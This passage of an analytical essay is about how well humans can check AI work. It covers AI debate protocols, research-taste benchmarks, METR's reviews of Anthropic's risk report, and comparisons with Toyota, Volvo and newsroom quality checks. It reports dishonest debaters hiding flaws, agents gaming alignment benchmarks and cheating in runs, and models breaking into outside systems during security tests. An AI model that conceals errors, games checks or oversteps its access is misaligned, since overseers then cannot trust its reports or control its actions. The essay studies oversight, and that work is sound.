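For example, suppose a debater claims that 8,633 is prime, meaning that no smaller number except 1 divides it exactly. Checking divisors up to 92 is enough, because any larger divisor would be paired with one in that range. The debater splits the claim into four: no divisor from 2 to 24, none from 25 to 47, none from 48 to 70, and none from 71 to 92. The last claim is false, since 8,633 is 89 times 97.

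Anyone with a calculator can find that mistake. But if the number has many hundreds of digits, a computer can quickly show that it is not prime without finding its divisors, and no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time. The critic then knows that one of the four claims is false but has to guess which. After three rounds of splitting, the critic has a 1 in 64 chance of guessing the false part, so the dishonest debater wins 63 times out of 64. Training on the results of such debates would reward the model for hiding its mistakes.

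A judge who rejected every argument in which the critic failed to locate a flaw would also reject the sound ones. Another remedy is to make the author write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. For the software change, this would mean documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible objection in advance. Debate was meant to avoid the need for such documentation, so it would lose most of its advantage.

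### Betting on where the doubt lies

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose changing the critic's job from finding the flaw to estimating probabilities. One model, the prover, splits the claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that part until they reach something a person can judge.

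The estimator can protect itself against a hidden flaw by giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. Suppose one of four parts is false and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 75% chance of being true. If the prover bets that this is too low, it gains 0.25 when the part is true and loses 0.75 when it is false, so its average gain is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. The prover therefore gains nothing by making an argument with a flaw that neither model can locate. The full protocol adds rewards in every round but uses the same idea.

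If all four parts are true and the prover knows it, the same bet wins 0.25 every time, so an estimator that expresses false doubt loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions the prover does best by answering correctly:

- **The prover knows the answers.** When its claim is true, it must be able to answer every smaller question that could come up.
- **The argument is stable.** Small doubts about the parts must not add up to a large doubt about the whole.
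- **The estimator has enough computing power.** It needs more than the prover, and the bound on how much more grows steeply with the number of parts in each split. Going from two parts to four multiplies it by 128, other things being equal.
- **The person judges the last step correctly.** The proof treats human judgement as the standard of truth.

An argument is stable with factor ρ if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. This must hold for every value of ε and however the errors coincide. In a chain of 64 links, a 1% chance of error in each link can make the conclusion wrong up to 64% of the time, so ρ is 64.

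An argument from many pieces of evidence is much less sensitive to errors. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. About 100 of the 400 would have to be wrong for the claim to fail. A 1% chance of error in each study can therefore make the claim wrong at most 4% of the time, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 with 6,000 studies in the same proportions.

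Even with a factor of 4, after three rounds of splitting the proof guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/256 of the most it could win on the final step. Training would have to pick up that difference amid a lot of noise.

If a true claim has no stable argument, the method rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, because their method cannot separate true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable. Their guarantee against dishonest provers does not require stability. They think scientific and legal arguments, which combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, will often be stable. It is unclear how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments.

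The theory was still changing in 2026. In a version dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues correct an error in the first version's main theorem, which came from their definition of stability. The 2025 version also made an argument stable by taking a majority vote among independent pieces of evidence, but the forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* points out that the judge cannot verify that the pieces are independent. According to the post, nobody who works on debate had checked this argument, but the basic worry is sound. The new definition allows for errors that occur together, but 400 studies that share one faulty measurement are still no better than a single study.

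The first attempt to train models this way failed to make them more truthful. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had two copies of a small language model debate reading-comprehension questions about long passages, with stronger models in place of the human judge. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory and the training method. The theory describes how two players behave once each has found its best strategy, but ordinary training may never get them there. They also say that the models' small size does not fully explain the failure, which is hard to accept because their models had one billion parameters, far fewer than the models people would want to supervise this way. The experiment shows that the proof does not guarantee success in practice, but leaves open whether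 larger models would do better.

### When checking the parts is enough

Ford's engineers could rely on separate tests because they had chosen tolerances that made any two good parts fit. A judgement needs something equivalent. Checks of the parts add up to a check of the whole if four conditions hold, which the transit question can illustrate:

1. **Each checker can judge their part from what they can see.** Anyone with the accounts can confirm what a similar line cost. Whether it really is similar takes someone who knows both cities.
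2. **The parts leave nothing decisive out.** If nobody asks about the cost of moving water pipes, every answer about costs can be right and the total still wrong.
3. **The answers fit together.** One person may estimate the cost of a route with few stations, while another estimates how many passengers a route with many would attract. Each estimate can be correct, but no single design has both the low cost and the high ridership.
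4. **The conclusion can survive the errors that remain.** If one design is $400 million cheaper, a mistake of $50 million does not change the choice. If it is $20 million cheaper, the mistake might.

Narrow checks can deal with much of the first and fourth conditions. The second and third require someone who understands the whole question, at least when it is split and when the answers are combined. An employer that keeps that person and gives them enough time can deskill most of the checking without losing much. If someone who doesn't understand the question splits it, careful work on the parts cannot make up for that.

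Formal mathematics comes closest to meeting all four. In a language such as Lean, a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones, so there are no gaps between the steps and practically no errors within them. *From 67% to 97%*, a write-up by the GitHub user igorrivin (2026), reports that a program called Aristotle produced proofs that passed this check for 97.6% of 823 problems from a classic textbook on analysis. As its subtitle, "When Your Theorem Prover Proves the Wrong Theorem", suggests, a proof can pass the check without proving the intended theorem.

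Before a computer can check a proof, someone or something has to translate the textbook problem into Lean. If the translation drops a condition or changes a definition, the proof can be correct at every step and still prove the wrong statement. The 97.6% figure counts all proofs that passed the computer's check, including any that proved the wrong statement. To find those, a person has to compare each formal statement with the original problem. This is usually quicker than checking the proof by hand, because the statement is much shorter, but it requires someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean.

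## Judging research when there is no answer key

Most research is not formal mathematics, so no program can check it. Someone has to decide whether a proposed experiment is worth four months of work, or whether a company's argument that its AI model is safe is sound. Experts often disagree about both, and nobody has an answer key to settle the matter.

### How ten researchers chose between proposals

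*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs, the best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time, and the researchers estimate that another human expert would agree 77% of the time.

The experts were ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, wrote the 135 proposals, three in answer to each of 45 questions. One question asked how to anticipate attacks that nobody had designed a test for. The experts' opinions became labels in four steps:

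1. Four researchers separately scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong.
2. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
3. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had strong confidence in both scores and had put them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label.
4. To estimate human accuracy, they compared the labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

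The experts had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

Before the discussions, the experts agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time. Overall agreement afterwards was 49%, so discussion alone did not help. Agreement reached 68% when the researcher felt strongly confident, but that was true of only 65 of 353 comparisons. The 77% therefore describes unusually clear cases. For an ordinary pair of proposals, knowing one expert's opinion barely helped predict another's.

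Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why. In 17% of disagreements, one person had misread the proposal. In 9%, someone did not know about earlier work, and in 6%, both found the text confusing. More time would probably resolve most of these. But 23% came from different predictions, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% came from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Careful reading does not remove these disagreements, so the task is hard to evaluate even without a time limit.

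### What agreement measures

Suppose two reviewers each pick the better proposal with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If they agree 77% of the time, *p* could be about 87% or about 13%, because two reviewers who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right. The formula does not apply if their mistakes are not independent, for example because both favour a technique that turns out to be useless.

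So the test measures how well a model predicts the preferences of a small group of researchers. This could be useful to a company that wants to sort proposals before those researchers read them. But a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

Some of the models' failures are clearly faults, no matter who is right about the proposals. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favored whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That leaves only about four correct among the other 18 pairs.

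With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little. When Sarah Wang reran the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored below it. Getting better at other tasks has not made models better at predicting these experts' judgments.

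Peer review shows how much human committees disagree. In 2014 and 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two independent committees review the same sample of papers. In 2021 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them, and the organisers estimated that rerunning the process would change about half the list of accepted papers.

The committees thus agreed on 77% of papers, the same figure as in TASTE. That is less impressive here because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5%, mostly by both rejecting them. The actual committees also read finished papers with results, which should be easier to judge than proposals.

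### Safety research that a benchmark can score

AI agents have done much better at safety research when a program could score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, and another model checked the code for cheating. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks.

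Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one it closed. They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method had to work on all of them. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero (the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0), while one that closed half the gap on all three would score 50%. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

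The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For all ten faults, the best method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. However, the comparison favours the agents because they tried between 44 and 221 methods for each fault, while the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result.

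Nobody had to judge in advance whether an agent's idea was promising, because half an hour of training showed how it scored. Someone still had to check that the score was valid. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including the use of training data that imitated the benchmark. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns more generally that it is hard to tell whether companies' training simply teaches models to game alignment benchmarks.

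It is not easy to judge the agents' research by reading their work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes research runs at the organisation Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred pull requests full of jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often formed mistaken impressions. The agents also often misunderstood what a task was for, and raised the score without addressing the question behind it.

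### METR's review of a safety argument

No benchmark can score a whole argument that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models is low. Two of the argument's eight main claims are that unknown, severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could happen. To refute the second, a reviewer has to think of a danger that Anthropic's own experts missed.

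METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

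The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

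In a spreadsheet of approvals, this review would look the same as one of Cigna's signatures, even though the reviewers rejected much of the support for the conclusion they accepted. Their reason matters because if the risk is low due to the models' limits, the conclusion may not hold for a more capable model. METR has also withheld approval, finding in May 2026 that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research (METR, 2026).

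More access might have made the October reviewers more certain. A few days before they published, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access like an employee's. In November, METR published a review of a different part of the August report, on automated AI research, after seeing extensive private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

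Access to private evidence did not remove the doubt. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check METR's judgement.

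### What a proof checker settles

In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how primes are distributed. The proof is in Lean (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026), so a reviewer's fatigue or awe at the result doesn't affect whether its steps pass.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. According to the hypothesis, the function equals zero only at numbers whose real part is ½, apart from a known series of zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Stating this in Lean takes a few lines, which a person still has to read.

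Suppose that, by mistake, those lines covered only numbers with a real part greater than 1. Mathematicians have long known that the zeta function has no zeros there. The statement that all such zeros have a real part of ½ would then be true because there are none, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. A reader also has to confirm that the file defines the zeta function in the usual way and that the proof does not rely on an unproved assumption.

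Nobody knows how to write the equivalent few lines for "this model will not cause a catastrophe".

When a research question has a definite answer, people can resolve disagreements about it even without a proof checker. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 98%. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the physicists' own solutions contained errors, but people could correct those errors by redoing the calculations.

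### Where the comparison with factory inspection fails

| | TASTE's experts | METR's October review | The Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit of work** | One proposal | A long argument with eight claims | A few lines of formal statement |
| **Standard** | Scoring guidelines and the expert's opinion | The reviewers' view of the evidence | The theorem as mathematicians understand it |
| **Time** | About ten minutes | Unstated, but "lightweight" | As long as the reader likes |
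| **Power to stop** | None | None, though METR can publish its criticism | A reader can reject the statement |
| **Faults caught** | Unknown | Unknown | Practically every gap in the proof |

None of this work measured how the reviewers' skill changes. If agents take over the experiments, new researchers will probably get less of the practice that this judgement depends on.

Someone else established which parts were faulty, so researchers can say that factory inspectors catch around 70% to 80% of faults on most tasks. Nobody can provide such an answer key for the proposals or for Anthropic's argument. A low catch rate in a factory also points to a problem that an employer can try to fix, such as haste or boredom. METR's reviewers could read every page attentively and still be wrong, because the same evidence fits both a safe model and one that hides its faults well.

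Airports can test screeners by adding images of guns to X-ray scans because people know what guns look like. Anthropic cannot use this method to test whether reviewers would catch a form of misalignment that nobody has imagined.

Adding more reviewers or more evidence helps less than it seems to. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated alignment research could produce badly misleading safety arguments even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. This could happen because studies share assumptions and methods, agents share training data, and human researchers share biases, so their errors are correlated. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If all five depend on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being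 false, the chance is at least one in ten.

### Partial tests and later results

One reply is that a reviewer can be well calibrated without an answer key for every item. A reviewer is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the claims they call 90% likely turn out to be true, and a sample of claims is enough to measure this.

Researchers can make some of the sample themselves by building model organisms, which are models given a deliberate fault, and checking whether a reviewer finds the fault. This measures how well the reviewer detects faults that somebody has already thought of.

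Real incidents provide another sample. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some transcripts, including ones that contained a fourth incident. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

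A scan that catches half of such incidents would find all four only about 6% of the time, so this one probably catches more than half. But its designers already knew about the four. The scan also began by looking for signs of internet access, so its success is little evidence of how well it catches misconduct that leaves no such sign.

Later results can also show who judged well. *TasteVal* (2026) scores judgements about experiments by how the experiments turned out, and its best model beat the human experts. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) uses moments when an agent had to choose between two directions, and labels the better one by the outcome. Advice from a model trained on such judgements raised another agent's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. The same paper notes that judgements of an idea often reverse once somebody has carried it out, which is a reason to be wary of labels like those in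 TASTE.

The outcomes of whole research projects are harder to interpret. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, looked up the papers' citations seven years later. Reviewers' scores correlated with citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting good ones. This is encouraging for anyone who mainly wants reviewers to catch faults, although citations measure attention as well as quality. *TastyBench* scored models on how well they predicted the speed at which papers gather citations, a measure its creators suspect is flawed.

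*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers in the same fields went on to publish. A proposal could differ from the published work because it was bad or because the field had overlooked the idea. Determining which still required expert reviewers, who gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that resembled no human paper.

Outcomes are least useful for checking a reviewer's judgment when the stakes are highest. Suppose a reviewer gives each new generation of models a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, when the true chance is 5%. Fifty generations would still pass without a catastrophe about 8% of the time. It would take 59 generations, or almost 30 years at two a year, for the chance of seeing no catastrophe to fall below 5%, and the models would have changed completely by then.

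*Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes testing evaluation methods, such as splitting up a judgement or having models debate it, on research with measurable results. People could then rely on the methods that worked to judge research without such results. This depends on whether success with the first kind of research carries over to the second, which is hard to test.

The disagreements among TASTE's experts suggest that experiments can settle only some disputes about research. If two people disagree about whether a technique will work on larger models, they can write down their forecasts and wait for somebody to try it. But no experiment will show whether novelty matters more than feasibility.

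## Workplaces that kept checking in skilled hands

An employer can divide work into small tasks and still leave the checking to the workers who do them. Near the end of Ford's chassis line, one man tagged defects for somebody else to repair. Toyota's assembly-line tasks were at least as short as Ford's, but the company expected every assembler to notice faults and gave each of them a way to stop the line.

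### How Toyota's assemblers stop the line

Toyota calls the principle *jidoka*. It goes back to Sakichi Toyoda, whose son founded the car company and who designed a loom that stopped by itself when a thread broke. On the assembly line, people do what the loom did:

1. An assembler who finds a fault, or cannot finish in time, pulls a cord above the line. A lamp shows which station needs help.
2. The team leader comes over, and the two of them try to fix the problem while the car is still moving through the station.
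3. If they succeed, the line never stops. Otherwise it stops when the car reaches the end of the station, so the fault goes no further.
4. Afterwards the team looks for the cause.

Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who developed much of the system, told people to ask "why" about five times. In an example from his book *Toyota Production System* (1978), a machine stops because a fuse has blown. The fuse blew because a bearing was short of oil, and the bearing was short of oil because the oil pump was weak. The pump was weak because its shaft had worn, and the shaft had worn because there was no strainer to keep metal scraps out. Someone who only replaced the fuse would soon have to replace it again.

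Stopping the line is expensive because everyone on it has to wait. If a car leaves the line every minute, a two-minute stop means two fewer cars. But a worn tool that damages every car would damage 480 in an eight-hour shift, so it is worth stopping early to find it. According to *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990), only a senior manager could stop the line in older mass-production plants.

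Rejecting one faulty AI draft is like replacing a blown fuse. Unless somebody finds out why the system made the mistake, it will probably make it again.

### From GM's Fremont plant to NUMMI

When General Motors closed its car plant in Fremont, California, in 1982, about a quarter of the workers were absent on a typical day and the union had more than 700 unresolved grievances. Adler's *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (1992) ranks the plant's productivity and quality among the worst in the company.

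Toyota and GM reopened the plant in 1984 as a joint venture called New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI. Toyota designed the cars and ran the factory. About 85% of the hourly workers had worked there before it closed, and so had the entire union leadership.

Sandberg (1995), in *Enriching Production*, brings together researchers who disagree about whether NUMMI or a very different Volvo plant was the better model. In one chapter Adler and the sociologist Robert Cole, who favour NUMMI, give these figures for labour, including office staff:

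| Plant | Hours per car |
|---|---|
| Old GM plant at Fremont, 1978 | 43.1 |
| GM's Framingham plant, 1986 | 40.7 |
| NUMMI, 1986 | 20.8 |
| Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan, 1986 | 18.0 |

They give no defect rate for the old plant, but they compare NUMMI's cars with other manufacturers'. In 1989, buyers reported 116 problems per 100 NUMMI cars in the first 90 days, compared with an average of 148 for all cars sold in the United States. By 1992 the figures were 83 and 125. These complaints are about faults that got past everyone in the factory, so they don't show whether NUMMI's workers caught a larger share of the faults or made fewer.

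Bill Borton told Adler that the department he managed, which pressed steel into body panels, had no inspectors on the line. Nine people made periodic checks, and anyone could repair a faulty part. The department scrapped 0.2% of its parts, compared with 3% or 4% at a typical GM plant. Borton wanted a culture in which "inspection is everybody's job", although the company also inspected the finished cars.

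NUMMI kept the work split into small tasks. Each assembler repeated a task of about 60 seconds and had to do it exactly as the person on the other shift did. But while the old GM plant had employed 82 industrial engineers, NUMMI had none to set work methods. Its workers timed their own jobs with a stopwatch, compared different methods and wrote down the best one. They took over some of the planning that Taylor had reserved for managers, and everyone agreed that they also worked harder than they had for GM.

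Workers who help make a plant more efficient may put themselves out of a job. NUMMI therefore promised not to lay anyone off unless its survival was at stake. In 1988 it ran at less than 60% of capacity but laid no one off, and it gave some workers training or improvement projects. Its suggestion scheme paid about $70 for an idea that saved the annual cost of one worker, and about $1,100 for one that saved the same amount in materials. Reviewers who help correct an AI system's errors may also make their own jobs unnecessary.

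It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the way people checked their work, because Toyota changed the car, the managers and the employment rules at the same time. The workforce also changed more than the 85% figure suggests. The old plant had laid off 5,700 people, and only about 1,900 of them were among the 2,200 NUMMI hired in its first 20 months. Everyone it hired had passed a three-day assessment.

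### Whole cars at Uddevalla

In 1989, Volvo opened a plant without an assembly line at Uddevalla, on Sweden's west coast. The planners first designed it for about 700 workers who would each do a two-minute task, but they ended with 48 small teams that worked in parallel, each building whole cars. Each worker's share of the work on a car took between one and a half and three and a half hours, according to the researcher Christian Berggren in *Point/Counterpoint*.

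In the summer of 1991, Uddevalla's assemblers found a fault that nobody had noticed at Torslanda, Volvo's conventional plant in Gothenburg. When a worker tightened the joint between two fuel pipes, the shorter pipe bent until it touched the plastic fuel tank, and might eventually have rubbed a hole in the tank. One person at Uddevalla fitted both pipes and tightened the joint, and so saw the pipe move. Torslanda split this work among three people at different stations, and the one who tightened the joint had not fitted the short pipe and had no instructions to check the others' work. After some persuasion, Volvo's designers came to look and changed the joint for the next year's cars.

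Each pipe was sound by itself, and the problem arose only when somebody joined them. Henrik Blomgren and Bo Karlson, who describe the case in Sandberg's book, don't claim that Torslanda would never have found the fault, however.

Skilled workers who could see the whole car still needed a routine for checking it. Volvo had expected Uddevalla's teams to produce excellent quality more or less automatically, but Berggren writes that quality was unstable until 1992, when new managers introduced systematic checks. Workers then had to check each other's work whenever they changed places, and quality improved markedly. Volvo's small plant at Kalmar, which had trained everyone in a strict procedure for finding faults and their causes, did better still. Buyers of one 1993 model reported 54 problems per 100 cars from Kalmar and 90 from Gothenburg.

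### The dispute over Uddevalla

Adler and Cole had little to go on when they compared Uddevalla with NUMMI. They cited a newspaper's estimate of 50 hours to assemble a car at Uddevalla and 22 at Japanese-owned plants in the United States, and had no comparable figures for quality. Berggren supplies some, apparently from the same customer survey that they used for NUMMI:

| Cars | Problems per 100 cars, 1992 |
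|---|---|
| NUMMI | 83 |
| Volvo, Uddevalla | 124 |
| All cars sold in the US | 125 |
| Volvo, Gothenburg | 144 |
| European brands | 158 |

Adler and Cole argue that short, standardised tasks help a whole organisation to learn. If everyone does a 60-second task the same way, saving two seconds is a visible gain of 3%, and the other shift can copy it the next day. In a two-hour task that each person does differently, the same saving is 0.03%, and nobody would notice it. They accept that individuals could learn more at Uddevalla, and they would rather have worked there. But they say that its teams were left on their own, which was closer to abandonment than to empowerment, and had no good way to pass on what they learned.

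Berggren replies that factors other than how people worked explain much of the gap. Volvo's cars were harder to assemble and had less precise body parts. Uddevalla ran at half its one-shift capacity, while NUMMI had adopted a system that Toyota had refined for decades. He thinks the rate of improvement is a better measure. Uddevalla needed 59 hours per car in late 1990 and 36 in the second half of October 1992. By then it had a programme for spreading good methods from team to team, which Adler and Cole had not seen when they visited in 1991.

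Berggren's objections are good reasons not to blame long tasks for the whole gap, but they don't show that Uddevalla would have closed it. The programme for sharing methods was only months old when Volvo decided to shut the plant. Torslanda is a fairer comparison because it built similar cars for the same company. In October 1992 the two plants needed roughly the same amount of labour, and Uddevalla's buyers reported fewer problems, although the survey covered only a small number of its cars. Splitting the work into short tasks therefore brought no clear advantage at Volvo.

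Both sides agree that the plant did not close because of poor performance. Adler and Cole (1993), in *Designed for Learning*, say that Volvo had far more capacity than it needed and expected to save on overheads by closing its two smaller plants. Its sales of large cars had fallen from 280,000 to 200,000 in three years. Berggren accepts that Volvo had to cut capacity but disputes its choice of plants. Volvo claimed that closing the two plants would save 350 million kronor a year. By his account, 100 million of that was an accounting change, and Uddevalla's representatives put the real saving from closing their plant at 50 million. He also points to pressure from Renault, then Volvo's partner, and from the Gothenburg unions, which defended their own members' jobs.

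Uddevalla closed in 1993. NUMMI closed in 2010, after GM went bankrupt and withdrew, so a plant's closure is weak evidence of how well its workers checked what they made.

### Experts who marked every exam again

Toyota and Volvo asked people to check work that they had done themselves or had watched colleagues do, whereas most reviewers of AI outputs check work they had no part in. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Cedric Faas and colleagues asked 12 people with experience of marking exams to supervise an AI system that marked student answers. Half knew computer science and half knew psychology. In groups of three, they had 20 minutes to check the AI's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

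Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found that there wasn't enough time for this and that it saved no work. Some felt frustrated, and others felt useless or bored. One participant concentrated on answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for points the AI had wrongly withheld, to save students from failing, and found the work more satisfying.

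The groups then designed a screen for the job. They wanted four things:

- **A clear role.** Two groups left out the "accept" button for individual answers, because it tempted them to mark everything again. One separated finding errors from correcting them.
- **Information about the AI.** They asked for its accuracy or confidence on each kind of question and the parts of an answer that had decided the mark.
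- **Work that matters.** They wanted to concentrate on borderline fails, or to add feedback and encouragement for students.
- **Contact with other people.** One group designed a "Board of Shame" where markers could share the oddest answers.

Sorting the answers by the AI's confidence could make a large difference. Suppose the AI has marked eight of the 82 answers wrongly, and a reviewer has time to check ten carefully. Ten chosen at random will contain about one error on average. If half the errors are among the ten answers the AI is least confident about, a reviewer who starts there will see four. But this reviewer will never see the errors the AI makes confidently, so somebody should also check a random sample.

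The workshops show what experts dislike about the job, but not whether the new designs would make them better at it, because Faas and colleagues did not count how many of the AI's mistakes people caught. Some requests might do harm. Several participants wanted an AI that behaved like a friendly colleague, and the researchers warn that this could bias their judgement.

### A newsroom where the reporter checks

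The Norwegian newspaper Bergens Tidende has avoided most of these problems by having reporters check AI versions of stories they wrote themselves. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 of their own stories a day. They are not allowed to use AI to write them, but an AI system writes a short version of each finished story. The story's reporter checks the short version, and then an editor does.

Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, reports estimates from the newspaper's development editor, Jan Stian Vold. A reporter takes between a few seconds and two minutes to check the AI's short version, compared with three to five minutes to write one by hand. The editor's review adds a minute or two. About one in ten of the AI's versions needs a correction, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the main point is missing.

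These are one editor's estimates, and Trattner discloses that the newspaper helps fund the research centre he directs. The newspaper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way, but it wouldn't know about errors nobody noticed. Still, the explanation makes sense. Reporters can see what the summary got wrong without researching the story again, and they keep up the skill they need for checking because they still write every day.

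At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, one AI model suggests headlines and search terms for about 200 articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions before a journalist sees them. In October 2026, across all the newsrooms that use the system, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts. This saves journalists from reading many of the bad suggestions, but it also makes faults rarer among those they do read, and people tend to catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rare.

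Trattner contrasts the newsroom with ordinary offices, where the person checking the work is often not the one who did it. Tate and Yang describe such offices in New Zealand, where the government hopes that AI will make up for a much smaller public service. People who know how to prompt an AI system use it to produce proposals and reports in fields they don't understand, then send them to experts for a "sanity check". If one such person sends out four reports in a morning and each takes an expert three hours to correct, the expert needs a day and a half to clear them.

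Some experts cope by letting AI outputs through. Tate and Yang also found burnout and high turnover in the organisations they spoke with. The juniors who might replace departing experts are losing their jobs or not getting hired. One senior manager said the company aimed to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. Such a company may save money for some years by using up expertise its staff acquired earlier.

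| | NUMMI | Uddevalla | Exam marking | Bergens Tidende |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit of work** | A one-minute task | A whole car or a large part of one | 82 exam answers | A summary of one's own story |
| **Standard** | A method the team wrote down | Written limits and knowledge of the whole car | A sample solution | The reporter's knowledge of the story |
| **Time** | 60 seconds, with help on call | 1.5 to 3.5 hours | 20 minutes | Up to two minutes |
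| **Power to stop** | Yes, with the cord | Yes, within the team | Could correct marks | Yes |
| **Faults caught** | Unknown, but few complaints | Unknown, but fewer complaints than Gothenburg | Not measured | Unknown |
| **Skill** | Narrow assembly, plus problem-solving | Broad | Largely unused | In daily use |

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to improve reviewers' jobs. They draw on earlier research but did not test the measures themselves. The evidence for the main ones is uneven:

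| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Planted errors | Tested. They raised catch rates in laboratory searches, and detection rose at airports that used them. |
| Rotation and breaks | Attention fades during long watches, but rotation seems untested with reviewers of AI outputs. |
| Regular work without AI | Not tested as a remedy for skill decay. |
| No output quotas | Indirect. Factory inspectors miss more when they have too little time. |
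| Authority to stop the work | Part of NUMMI's system, but nobody has isolated its effect. |

Planting errors for reviewers to catch has the best support, though only for faults someone can anticipate. Asking reviewers to form their own view first, another popular proposal, did not help the people who listened to heart sounds.

Regular work without AI is a plausible way to maintain skill, but it may not be enough. Doctors at the Polish colonoscopy clinics still worked without AI on some days, and their detection rate on those days fell anyway. Working without AI also reduces output. If AI makes people three times as fast and they work without it one day in five, they do the equivalent of 13 days of unaided work a week instead of 15.

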